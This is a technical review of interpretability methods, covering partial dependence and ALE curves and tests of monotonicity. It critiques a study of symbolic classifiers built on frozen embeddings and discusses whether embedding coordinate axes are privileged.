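Setting x_j to v in every item adds g_j(v) to every prediction and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the PDP is g_j(v) plus a constant. For ALE, every item in interval k has the same difference, g_j(z_k) − g_j(z_{k−1}). Summing these differences through interval m gives g_j(z_m) − g_j(z_0). The two curves therefore differ only by a constant at the interval edges, however strongly the coordinates are correlated. This holds exactly in any sample with no empty intervals.

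A real disagreement between the PDP and ALE curves for x_j requires both dependence between x_j and the other coordinates and interaction in the model. The curves agree for additive models even when the features are correlated, so the warning in the textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* that a PDP "cannot be trusted" with correlated features is too strong for those models. The curves also agree, apart from sampling error, when x_j is independent of the other coordinates, even if the interactions are large, so agreement does not rule out interactions. Khorshidi and colleagues attribute some disagreements between their curves to correlated coordinates, but correlation alone could not have produced them.

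The scale matters because an additive class score does not make the probability additive. The sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1, so a coordinate's effect on the probability depends on the values of the others. With two classes, an additive score still makes both curves rise and fall in the same places, though by different amounts. With a softmax over several classes, even the direction can differ, because the same coordinate can raise the probability for some items and lower it for others. Computing both curves on a scale where the model might be additive avoids differences caused only by the scale. For example, Apley plotted the log-odds of a high income in census data instead of its probability. In a softmax with more than two classes, the log-odds of one class against the rest are not additive either, so it is better to use the class score or the difference between two classes' scores.

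### What a high correlation on a curve can hide

An effect curve can easily reach a ρ near 1 or −1. Separately trained logistic classifiers are monotone in each coordinate by construction, so the PDP and ALE curves for any coordinate with a nonzero weight have a ρ of exactly 1 or −1, even if that coordinate barely separates the class.

A curve can also score highly without being monotone. Khorshidi and colleagues computed their curves on 20 quantile bins. If a 20-point curve rises steadily to the 17th point and then falls at the same pace over the last three, its ρ is still 0.96, although the average effect reverses for roughly the top 15% of items. If a curve is monotone except that two neighbouring points are swapped, ρ is 0.998, and with three such swaps it still rounds to 1.00. In their methods section, Khorshidi and colleagues define the monotonicity score differently, as the fraction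 of the coordinate's range over which the slope is consistent, but their results table gives absolute values of ρ. By the definition in the methods section, the curve with the falling end would score about 0.84.

How far the curve rises does not affect ρ, so a probability that climbs from 0.500 to 0.501 gets the same score as one that climbs from 0.01 to 0.99.

An average curve can also conceal items that move in opposite directions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per item, which they call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The PDP is the average of these curves. To show the difference, they generated 1,000 observations from

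y = 0.2·x_1 − 5·x_2 + 10·x_2·[x_3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x_3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The effect of x_2 is therefore +5 per unit for half of the items and −5 for the other half. They fitted boosted decision trees to the data. The PDP for x_2 was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

In this example, ρ would be even more misleading if x_3 were at least zero for 60% of the items. The true function's PDP would then be a rising straight line with a ρ of 1, although the effect would still be negative for the other 40%.

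The same thing happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues used a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict house prices in districts of Boston. The PDP for the age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But the individual curves showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few. The slopes of these curves were close to zero for all districts below an age of about 60. Above that age, some were positive and others negative.

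Similar reversals occur when researchers steer language models. They add a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations to encourage some behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews experiments in which steering worked on average for many behaviours but had no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

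A further weakness of ALE is that its curve is more likely than a set of independent values to be monotone by chance, because each point is a running sum. Suppose a coordinate had no consistent effect, so that the average step in each interval was equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other steps. A five-point curve has four steps, and the chance that all four go the same way, making the curve perfectly monotone, is 2·(1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Five independent values are in rising or falling order in only 2 of their 120 possible arrangements, a chance of 1/60.

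With 20 points, even a running sum would have only about a 1 in 262,000 chance of being perfectly monotone. Perfect monotonicity would show that the average local effect has the same sign in every interval. But fairly high correlations would still be common. If the steps are independent and equally variable, a straight line accounts for 60% of the expected variance of a 20-point running sum, compared with 5% for 20 independent values. The standard p-value for ρ assumes independent points, so it is invalid for an ALE curve and also for a PDP, whose neighbouring points average almost the same predictions.

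### Stronger tests

The easiest improvement is to report the size of the effect next to ρ. Arni, Blanco and Prabhu (2025) do this in *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts* for a network that compresses measurements of brief radio signals from space into 16 coordinates and predicts whether the source of a signal will repeat. They moved each coordinate from −3 to 3 and recorded how much the average predicted probability changed. It changed by more than 0.1 for eight coordinates, with a maximum of 0.19. Khorshidi and colleagues also report the range of each PDP. The size of the effect depends on how far one moves the coordinate, so it is safer to stay within the range that most items occupy. How much the effect matters also depends on how common the class is. An increase of 0.1 is modest if half of the items belong to the class, but it would triple the probability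 if only 5% do.

Sign consistency, the share of items with a positive slope, can show whether items move in opposite directions. It would be 0.6 in the modified example from Goldstein and colleagues, even though ρ is 1. Slopes only describe small steps, so one can also count the items whose ICE curve never changes direction.

Isotonic regression tests the shape of the relationship more directly. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, by replacing neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. Suppose we sort the items by a coordinate and divide them into five equal groups, in which 2%, 4%, 9%, 7% and 18% of items belong to the class. The isotonic fit is 2%, 4%, 8%, 8% and 18%. We then compare its predictions on new items with those of a curve that is free to rise and fall. If the free curve predicts clearly better, the dip is real and the relationship is not monotone.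 If it doesn't, assuming monotonicity loses little accuracy. Because this test uses class labels, it measures the coordinate's association with the class. It does not show how the classifier's output would change if only that coordinate changed.

A low ρ leaves open whether a coordinate is unrelated to the class or related to it in a non-monotone way. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, introduced a measure, ξ, that can tell these cases apart. To compute it, one sorts the items by the coordinate, writes down the outcome's ranks r_1, …, r_n in that order, and adds up the jumps between neighbours:

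ξ = 1 − 3·Σ |r_{i+1} − r_i| / (n² − 1)

If the outcome depends on the coordinate, items with neighbouring coordinate values tend to have similar outcomes, so the jumps between their outcome ranks are small. For example, a slightly lopsided U-shape might give nine items the ranks 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The jumps add up to 15, so ξ = 1 − 45/80 = 0.44, while ρ is only 0.17. In large samples, ξ approaches 0 only if the coordinate and outcome are independent, and 1 only if the coordinate determines the outcome. In small samples without ties, the maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is 0.70 for nine items and about 0.86 for 20.

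Class labels require the version of the formula that allows for ties. Its large-sample limit is the variance of the class's probability given the coordinate, divided by π(1 − π), where π is the class's share of the data. A coordinate that separates the class perfectly therefore scores 1 whatever π is. A coordinate with members at both extremes and only non-members in between also scores 1, even if its AUC is 0.5.

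ξ has its own limitations. It does not show whether a relationship rises or falls, so it complements ρ and cannot replace it. It is also pointless to apply it to an effect curve, because the height of a curve is always a function of position and any smooth curve will score close to the maximum.

A high ξ also doesn't imply a sensible relationship. In Francis Galton's 1875 data on 700 sweet peas, Chatterjee found a ξ of 0.11 for predicting the size of daughter peas from mother peas and 0.92 for predicting mother peas from daughter peas. Each recorded daughter size occurred with only one mother size, in no sensible order. He attributes this to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded.

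ξ is a relatively weak test of independence. Shi, Drton and Han (2020) proved in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* that it is worse than three older rank-based measures at detecting certain weak dependencies, and they recommend the older measures for testing. Yin (2026), in *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, proposes a refined version that controlled false positives better in finite-sample simulations.

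Formal tests of monotonicity start from the hypothesis that a curve never falls and look for evidence against it. One such test estimates the slope in many overlapping windows along the coordinate and records the most negative slope relative to its standard error. It then simulates many new datasets from the isotonic fit and checks how often a value at least as negative arises by chance. Finding no violation does not prove monotonicity, since a small sample can easily miss a shallow dip, so it is more informative to report the largest decline that the data cannot rule out. If the classifier is an explicit formula, one can sometimes differentiate it and prove, without sampling, that the slope keeps its sign over a whole range of inputs.

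All of these tests are too optimistic when applied only to the best of many coordinates. If a coordinate is unrelated to a class, the sampling variance of its AUC is about 1/(12nπ(1 − π)), as Walz and colleagues note. The test set of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, has 7,532 posts. For a topic with 5% of them, the standard deviation of an unrelated coordinate's AUC is 0.015. Among 768 unrelated coordinates that are independent of each other, the most extreme AUC would typically be about 0.55 or 0.45. With only 1,000 posts, it would be about 0.64 or 0.36. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 768 coordinates and 20 topics, an AUC would have to be above 0.57 or below 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level on the full test set. Alternatively, one can choose the coordinates and their expected directions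 on one half of the items and test them on the other half.

A better control for effect curves is to shuffle the training labels, refit the classifier, select its most influential coordinates again and compute ρ on their curves. The shuffled runs would show what values of ρ the fitting method tends to produce by itself.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of control. They recorded the internal activations of six language models for numbers of different sizes, projected the activations onto a single direction, and computed ρ between the numbers and their positions along it. For comparison, they used random letter sequences of matching lengths and assigned each a value by reading it as a base-26 number.

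Along the direction of greatest variance, ρ was between 0.93 and 0.97 for numbers in five of the six models. For letter sequences, it was only 0.11 in GPT-2 but 0.89 in two other models. Along a direction fitted to the target values, ρ for letter sequences was between 0.81 and 0.93, and in two models it was higher than for numbers. Some of this order probably reflects length, since longer sequences have larger values in base 26. Length could also explain a ρ of 0.9 for numbers, since longer numbers are also larger.

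## Monotone coordinates in a symbolic classifier built on frozen embeddings

The most direct evidence for monotone coordinates comes from Khorshidi and colleagues, who searched for explicit formulas that turn a frozen embedding into class scores. These formulas can multiply and divide coordinates as well as add them, so unlike a logistic classifier, they could have produced curves of almost any shape. Monotone curves would therefore be informative.

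The experiments covered five tasks. Two used ModernBERT embeddings to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and the topics of 20 Newsgroups posts. Two used DINOv2 embeddings to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The fifth used SigLIP embeddings to decide whether a caption belongs to an image, and every correct caption was paired with a wrong one that was hard to rule out.

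For the caption task, Khorshidi and colleagues averaged neighbouring pairs of SigLIP coordinates, which reduced the image and caption embeddings from 1,152 numbers to 576 each, and then joined the two embeddings. Each "coordinate" in this task is therefore a direction with two nonzero weights, so only the other four tasks test the claim about single coordinates.

### The search for a formula

Khorshidi and colleagues used genetic programming, which improves a population of random formulas by selection and recombination:

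1. Split the coordinates into three to five groups, called views. The splitting method favours coordinates that are informative about the class and not redundant with others in the same view.
2. For each view, create 30 random candidates. Their formulas combine coordinates from that view and constants between −10 and 10, using only +, −, × and ÷. Division is "protected", so it returns a safe value if the divisor is zero.
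3. Form teams with one candidate from each view, add up their outputs to get the class scores, and apply a softmax.
4. Measure how much probability each team gives to the correct classes.
5. Keep the best candidates and create new ones. About 84% of these come from swapping parts between two formulas and 14% from random changes, and the rest are copies.
6. Repeat for up to 150 generations.

The score for class c is

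z_c = f_c1(view 1) + f_c2(view 2) + … + f_cV(view V)

where V is the number of views. Two coordinates can interact in a class score only if they belong to the same view.

*Multi-population Ensemble Genetic Programming via Cooperative Coevolution and Multi-view Learning for Classification* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, describes the search in more detail. Each candidate has ten formulas, and gradient descent fits the weights on their outputs. The team tested the method on eight datasets, including sensor readings, gene expression and speech, but compared it only with ordinary genetic programming. This version of the method combines the views by a weighted sum of their probabilities, whereas the embedding study adds their scores. Neither paper has a linear baseline, so neither shows whether the formulas do better than a linear probe.

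The description of the views doesn't match the results. According to the description, a view stops growing at a tenth of the coordinates, and only a fifth of its coordinates then leave the pool, so later views could reuse the others. But the four sentiment views contain 178, 195, 201 and 194 coordinates, about a quarter of the total each. These add up to 768, as they would if every coordinate were in exactly one view.

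### Choosing one model per task

Khorshidi and colleagues ran the search 30 times for each task with different random seeds and scored each result by macro-F1 on validation data. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes. Among the runs within one standard error of the best, they chose the least complex model.

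They then applied temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class ranks first. The fitted values of T ranged from 1.10 for sentiment to 1.85 for newsgroups. On newsgroups, scaling reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.058 to 0.014.

| Task | Coordinates used | Mean F1 of 30 runs | F1 of chosen model | AUC of chosen model |
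|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 31 of 768 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| Newsgroups | 113 of 768 | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.888 |
| Digits | 17 of 1,024 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| Photographs | 76 of 1,024 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.959 |
| Captions | 34 of 1,152 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.933 |

These models are very sparse, with the median digit formula using only four coordinates. If the results are right, a person could check a digit classifier by reading 17 numbers per image, although the formulas that combine them may still be hard to follow.

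### Two monotone coordinates and a third

For each chosen model, Khorshidi and colleagues ranked the coordinates by importance, the average absolute size of the terms in which a coordinate appears. Their table gives the absolute value of ρ on the PDP and ALE curves of the top three coordinates per task:

| Task | Coordinate | Importance | ρ on PDP | ρ on ALE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
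| Sentiment | 687 | 10.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | increasing |
| | 112 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | decreasing |
| | 459 | 8.5 | 0.49 | 0.64 | non-monotone |
| Newsgroups | 112 | 148.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | increasing |
| | 687 | 142.4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | decreasing |
| | 700 | 93.0 | 0.58 | 0.16 | decreasing |
| Digits | 618 | 29.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | increasing |
| | 303 | 20.3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | decreasing |
| | 782 | 6.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | decreasing |
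| Photographs | 721 | 191.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | increasing |
| | 812 | 149.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | decreasing |
| | 404 | 149.7 | 0.71 | 0.96 | decreasing |
| Captions | 1100 | 60.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | increasing |
| | 400 | 51.9 | 0.95 | 1.00 | decreasing |
| | 800 | 47.7 | 0.55 | 0.66 | decreasing |

In every task, the top two coordinates reach at least 0.95 on both curves, and one rises while the other falls. Many of the effects are also large. The average probability changes by 0.52 along each of the two sentiment coordinates, by 0.37 and 0.36 along the newsgroup pair, by 0.50 along photograph coordinate 721, and by 0.52 and 0.36 along the caption pair, but the change for digits is tiny.

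Khorshidi and colleagues conclude that two nearly linear axes with opposite signs carry most of the signal in the models, while a third coordinate adds a nonlinear correction specific to the dataset. They suggest that simple arithmetic can approximate the class boundaries in the embedding spaces of all three encoders.

The importance scores mostly don't support treating the third coordinate as a minor correction. In the photograph model, it is almost exactly as important as the second (149.7 against 149.9). It has 92% of the second coordinate's importance for captions and 85% for sentiment. It looks like a minor correction only in the digit model, where the figure is 32%. The study's text also lists photograph coordinate 812 among the local nonlinear corrections with a small effect on the average probability, although the table describes its effect as clean.

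The opposite signs are weak evidence of structure. An encoder could negate any coordinate without losing information, and if signs were random, a pair would have opposite signs half the time. The chance of this happening in all five pairs would be 1 in 32. For newsgroups, digits and photographs, the signs also depend on the class, which the table doesn't name.

Coordinates 687 and 112 appear in both text tasks, which is more striking. If two of ModernBERT's 768 coordinates were picked at random for each task, the same pair would come up in both about once in 295,000 cases. A few of ModernBERT's coordinates may be useful for many tasks, or the repetition may be an artefact of the search. Checking how well each coordinate separates the classes by itself would help distinguish these explanations.

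One caption result is odd because coordinate 400 lies in the image half of the joined embedding. If each image appears equally often with correct and wrong captions, an image coordinate alone cannot indicate whether a caption matches. The swing of 0.36 in average probability may come from altered embeddings that no real image would produce.

### One model, and a few of its coordinates

All these curves describe fitted formulas. The encoder doesn't classify sentiment, and a different formula with the same accuracy could use other coordinates or produce differently shaped curves for the same ones. Khorshidi and colleagues call their formulas surrogates, but they fitted them to the true class labels rather than to another classifier's decisions. They acknowledge that the formulas explain decisions in terms of coordinates and don't connect those coordinates to words or image regions.

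The table covers 15 of the 271 coordinates that the five chosen models use in total. It contains no curves for the coordinates the models don't use. Some of these may separate the classes just as well, since a search that needs only a few coordinates gains nothing from including two that carry the same information.

Khorshidi and colleagues give each leading coordinate a "selected" percentage, which is roughly 4–10% for the leading sentiment coordinates, 10% for the top newsgroup pair and 21–31% for the top digit pair. Their text defines it as the share of a model's class formulas that contain the coordinate. That cannot be right for sentiment, where a model has two formulas and the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The figure caption defines it as the share of runs. If the caption is right, even the most frequent sentiment coordinate appeared in only about three of the 30 runs, so most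 runs reached their accuracy without it.

The same figure contains a second set of numbers, such as 91 for newsgroup coordinate 112. The text treats them as exponents, but they are more plausibly expected counts, as the caption labels them. Doubling a coordinate would multiply a term containing its 91st power by about 2.5 × 10²⁷, so the resulting curve would be very unlikely to look nearly linear.

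### The digit formulas

The digit model is small enough to check by hand. Khorshidi and colleagues print one formula for each of the ten classes, and in ordinary notation the first three are:

z_1 = x_618 + x_303 − x_12·x_901 / (x_618 + x_303 − 1.73)

z_2 = x_618 − x_303 − x_447 / (x_21·(x_618 + x_303 − 0.42))

z_3 = x_618 + x_303·(x_782 − x_5 / (x_618 + x_782 − 2.1))

All ten formulas start with x_618, with a weight of 1. This term is the same in every class score, so it cancels out in the softmax. Coordinate 618, supposedly the dominant axis for digits, can therefore affect the classification only through the fractions. Weights that differ between classes would prevent the cancellation, but none seem to be missing, because the printed formulas contain 21 additions, 19 subtractions, 10 multiplications and 10 divisions, the same totals that Khorshidi and colleagues report.

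This cancellation may explain why the partial dependence curve for coordinate 618 is almost flat. Khorshidi and colleagues attribute the flatness to the narrow range of probabilities for single digits, with curves centred near 0.5. But the ten probabilities sum to 1, so a calibrated model should give each digit an average probability of about 0.1. They also report a large accumulated local effect for the same coordinate. That would make sense if they calculated the accumulated local effect for the class score, which x_618 raises, and the partial dependence for a probability, which it barely changes.

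Coordinate 303, labelled "decreasing", behaves differently from class to class. Outside the fractions, it has weight +1 in two formulas and −1 in two others. In the remaining six, other coordinates multiply or divide it. In the third formula, for example, if x_618 and x_5 are zero, the score is x_303·x_782, so raising x_303 raises the score for images where x_782 is positive and lowers it for images where x_782 is negative.

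The fractions also make the score jump. Suppose x_12·x_901 = 1 in the first formula. The score is about 102 when x_618 + x_303 is 1.72 and about −98 when the sum is 1.74. These are ordinary values for two coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. If both were normally distributed and independent, about 11% of images would have a sum above the jump. Protected division prevents an error when the divisor is zero, but it doesn't make the formula smooth on either side.

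The digit formulas also conflict with the description of the model. Khorshidi and colleagues say that the digit classes use nearly separate sets of coordinates, yet all ten formulas contain both coordinates 618 and 303. The fractions also link all 17 coordinates through x_618, so all of them would have to come from the same view, and the other three views would contribute nothing.

### Accuracy that is hard to reconcile

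The macro-F1 of 0.991 and AUC of 0.933 reported for caption matching can't both be right. The task has two equally common classes, so this F1 means that about 99.1% of the correct captions score above the classifier's cut-off and about 99.1% of the wrong ones score below it. Any correct caption above the cut-off outscores any wrong caption below it. These pairs make up 0.991 × 0.991, or 98.2%, of all pairs of one correct and one wrong caption, so the AUC must be at least about 0.98.

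Temperature scaling cannot explain the gap, because with two classes it leaves the order of the items unchanged. The sentiment results have the same problem. If the two classes are about equally common, an F1 of 0.979 implies an AUC of at least 0.958, but the reported value is 0.941. The argument doesn't directly apply to the tasks with ten or twenty classes, where the predicted class depends on comparing several scores rather than on a single cut-off.

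The sentiment F1 is also surprisingly high. It would mean that a formula using 31 frozen coordinates beat both versions of ModernBERT that Warner and colleagues fully retrained for this task. The base version, which also has 768 coordinates, classified 96.0% of the development sentences correctly, and the large version 97.1%. The datasets and metrics differ slightly, but accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly the same when the classes are balanced.

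Results for other frozen embeddings make the figure harder to believe:

| Method | Encoder | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Large ModernBERT | 86.7% |
| Best linear probe among eleven encoders | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 91.3% |
| Small neural network, then a linear probe | Harrier-0.6B | 93.3% |
| Many prompts and layers combined | RoBERTa-large | 95.1% |

Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) obtained the first result in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* by averaging the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence and fitting the probe to at most 10,000 examples. This result is the closest available substitute for the missing linear baseline, although their model is larger than the one Khorshidi and colleagues seem to have used. The gap between 86.7% and an F1 of 0.979 is about 11 points, far more than chance differences between test sets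 of this size would produce.

The next two come from *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026), which used 4,000 training sentences. The small neural network could combine all the coordinates nonlinearly, so a lack of nonlinearity doesn't explain the whole gap. More training sentences would probably help these methods somewhat.

Getting better results from a frozen encoder can take considerable effort. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, placed each sentence in several prompts such as "It was ___", read the encoder's activations at 12 layers, and chose among 113 candidate classifiers. The system used 216 vectors of 1,024 numbers per sentence and the encoder's own predictions for the missing word. With 8,192 training labels, it reached 95.1%, slightly above the 94.2% from ordinary retraining of the encoder but below the figure reported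 for 31 coordinates.

It is also unclear which test labels Khorshidi and colleagues used. They list 1,821 test sentences and cite a copy of SST-2 from GLUE, a collection of language tasks whose organisers don't publish the test labels. For this reason, Moghadasi tested on the 872 validation sentences, and *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) also reports validation results. Khorshidi and colleagues may have taken the labels from the original Stanford dataset, which includes them.

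### Coordinates that don't exist

The longer formulas have a more basic problem, which is that some of them use coordinates the embeddings don't have. The newsgroup formulas use coordinates 778 and 831, but ModernBERT's embedding has only 768. The photograph formulas use 1031 to 1033 and 1041 to 1043, but this DINOv2 embedding has only 1,024. These coordinates are out of range whether counting starts at zero or one.

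The coordinate numbers also follow patterns. In the photograph model, the formula for class 4 uses coordinates 401, 402 and 403, the formula for class 9 uses 901, 902 and 903, and the formula for class 10 uses 1001, 1002 and 1003. These formulas also contain constants equal to a tenth of the class number (0.4, 0.9 and 1.0). The caption formulas contain groups of coordinates spaced 101 apart, such as 101, 202, 303 and 104, 205, 306.

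A coordinate's number is unrelated to its content, and the search draws its constants at random from −10 to 10, so selection would be extremely unlikely to produce these sequences. Long stretches of the formulas also repeat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the same order. One newsgroup formula nests operations more than 20 levels deep, although the search settings limit formulas to ten levels.

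These patterns suggest that the printed formulas did not come directly from the search that Khorshidi and colleagues describe. The cause is unclear and could be a placeholder, a faulty export or a later reconstruction. Khorshidi and colleagues state that they computed all their results from these formulas, including the accuracy figures and the curves, so the problem affects the monotonicity table as well as the printed appendix.

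There seems to be no revised version or independent replication. A new run could start with a linear probe on the same embeddings and test labels, to check whether the probe can reach an F1 of 0.979. It could then save the formulas from all 30 runs and plot the curves for each named class. Khorshidi and colleagues did not repeat the search after randomly rotating the embeddings. Doing so would show whether monotone pairs appear only along the original axes or along whatever axes this kind of search is run on.

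## Whether the coordinate axes are special

Many training objectives give the same loss for every rotated version of an embedding. If training settles on an arbitrary rotation, a single coordinate is no more likely than any other direction to line up with a class. But some parts of a network and some training methods treat coordinates individually. Recent experiments have given conflicting results about how much that matters.

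### The case for arbitrary axes

Suppose one layer outputs the vector x and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any rotation matrix R, whose inverse is its transpose Rᵀ,

W·x = (W·Rᵀ)·(R·x)

If R is a rotation, a network that outputs R·x and then applies the weights W·Rᵀ computes the same function as one that outputs x and applies W. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, apply this argument to the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Each layer reads and writes through weight matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and compensate in the weights. They made a trained language model's normalisation independent of the axes and then rotated its stream in this way, and the loss barely changed.

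Losses built on dot products have the same symmetry, because (R·x)·(R·y) = x·y. If we rotate all of SigLIP's image and caption embeddings by the same rotation R, every score stays the same, and so does the loss. With a linear classifier, we can apply any invertible matrix to the embedding, even one that stretches it, and keep every class score the same by changing the weights to match. For example, we can double a coordinate and halve its weights. SigLIP's embeddings must have length 1, which rules out stretching and leaves only rotations and reflections.

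There is also a result in the other direction. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that for a large family of models, the training objective determines the representation up to a linear map. The idea is easiest to see for two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every item. Equal probabilities imply equal differences between class scores. Leaving out the constants, each class c then gives an equation

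(w_c − w_0)·x = (w′_c − w′_0)·x′

where x and x′ are the two embeddings of the same item and class 0 is a fixed reference class. With d coordinates, we can stack d of these equations into M·x = M′·x′. If the rows of M are independent, M has an inverse and x = M⁻¹·M′·x′. The same matrix converts one embedding into the other for every item.

The proof needs at least d + 1 classes with sufficiently varied weights. *All or None* (2024) calls this the diversity condition and derives a weaker form of equivalence for language models that violate it. The proof also needs exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) constructs pairs of models with nearly equal probabilities but very different representations that are not related by any linear map.

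The vector just before the last linear layer is the easiest case. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear. If two trained networks have the same outputs, their representations at such a layer differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Here L measures how much the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances, so the error is zero if those layers preserve distances exactly.

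These theorems describe which representations fit the data equally well. Training may still favor some of these representations over others.

### What breaks the symmetry

An elementwise nonlinearity applies the same function to each coordinate separately. The most common example is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the next layer's weights can't compensate for a rotation that comes before a ReLU.

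In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved that ReLUs can force different networks to share axes. If a linear map connects two networks' representations just before a ReLU, and another connects them one layer later, then each coordinate that the task uses must match a single coordinate in the other network, up to scale. A ReLU creates a kink wherever its coordinate crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove a kink, so the kinks must be in the same places in both networks. Harder tasks use more coordinates, so they force more axes to match.

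Normalisation can also depend on the axes. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, subtracts the average of all the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale.

The optimiser is a less obvious cause. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step goes in the direction (1, 0). If we rotate the problem so that the gradient becomes (0.8, 0.6), the first step goes in the direction (1, 1). Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

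Elhage and colleagues tried to find out which of these causes matters for the residual stream. In a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, they would be spread over all the coordinates and such outliers would be very unlikely. They measured this with the kurtosis of each activation vector, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher if a few values are extreme. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the original basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

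They then changed the model in several ways:

- With a normalisation that works the same way in every rotated basis, the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.
- With one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers during training, the kurtosis of the stream was 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers' weights used.
- With a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes, only small traces of the outliers remained.

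The rotated models performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need special axes to work. The outliers appeared in whatever coordinates the weights were stored in, which are the coordinates Adam operates on. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the outliers but did not test this directly.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) compares two training runs of the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, one with Adam and one with gradient descent with momentum. The runs continued until their losses were equal, which took about 16 times as many steps without Adam. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. This is strong evidence about outliers in one small model, but not about what coordinates mean, because a coordinate with huge values may be unrelated to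 any class.

### Which causes reach an embedding

Khorshidi and colleagues used only transformer encoders, none of which applies an elementwise nonlinearity to its output. The nonlinearities act inside the layers on a separate, wider set of numbers, and a weight matrix then mixes the results into the residual stream. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi therefore doesn't apply directly to these embeddings. It is more relevant to older image classifiers such as ResNet-50, whose embedding is an average of ReLU outputs. Its coordinates are never negative, but most rotations would make some of them negative.

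ModernBERT and DINOv2 both end with a layer normalisation, which gives each coordinate its own scale. But Khorshidi and colleagues rescaled these coordinates to equal variance, so a large scale alone can't explain why their search picked coordinates 687 and 112. SigLIP's scaling to length 1 works the same way in every rotated basis.

That leaves the optimiser as a possible cause, since all three encoders were trained with Adam or a similar optimiser. The nonlinearities may also have an indirect effect. If a coordinate of the residual stream gets most of its input from a few activations inside a layer, it can vary with the same features of the input as they do. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that Adam could encourage this, but they didn't test it.

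### The rotation test in image networks

Early studies of image networks gave conflicting answers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most strongly activated random combinations of units looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated single units, which suggested that the axes were arbitrary. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with labelled image regions and found that fewer axes matched a human concept the further they rotated the representation. Their measure was better than judging coherence by eye, since people can see a theme in almost any set of similar images, but it depended on a hand-picked list of concepts.

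One can avoid such a list by comparing two networks with each other:

1. Run the same items through both networks.
2. For each coordinate of network B, find the coordinate of network A that correlates with it most strongly.
3. Average these correlations, preferably on items that played no part in the matching.
4. Rotate network A's coordinates at random and repeat.

If the axes are arbitrary, rotating them makes no difference on average. At the opposite extreme, two networks would have identical coordinates in a different order. With 768 uncorrelated coordinates, a random rotation would then lower the average correlation between matched coordinates from 1 to about 0.12.

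In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) ran a test of this kind on ResNet20 and VGG16, two convolutional image classifiers. They compared networks with different random starting weights, different architectures and different training images. In each comparison, the match was best along the original axes and declined gradually as they rotated one network, in both early and late layers.

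They also improved the matching. If each coordinate can be paired with its best match without restriction, a network with many coordinates looks similar to everything. In their example, networks X and Y have three coordinates each and nothing in common, while network Z contains copies of all six. Both X and Y match Z perfectly under unrestricted matching, which could suggest that X matches Y. Their "soft" matching gives every coordinate of both networks equal weight, so X and Z score only 50%, as do Y and Z.

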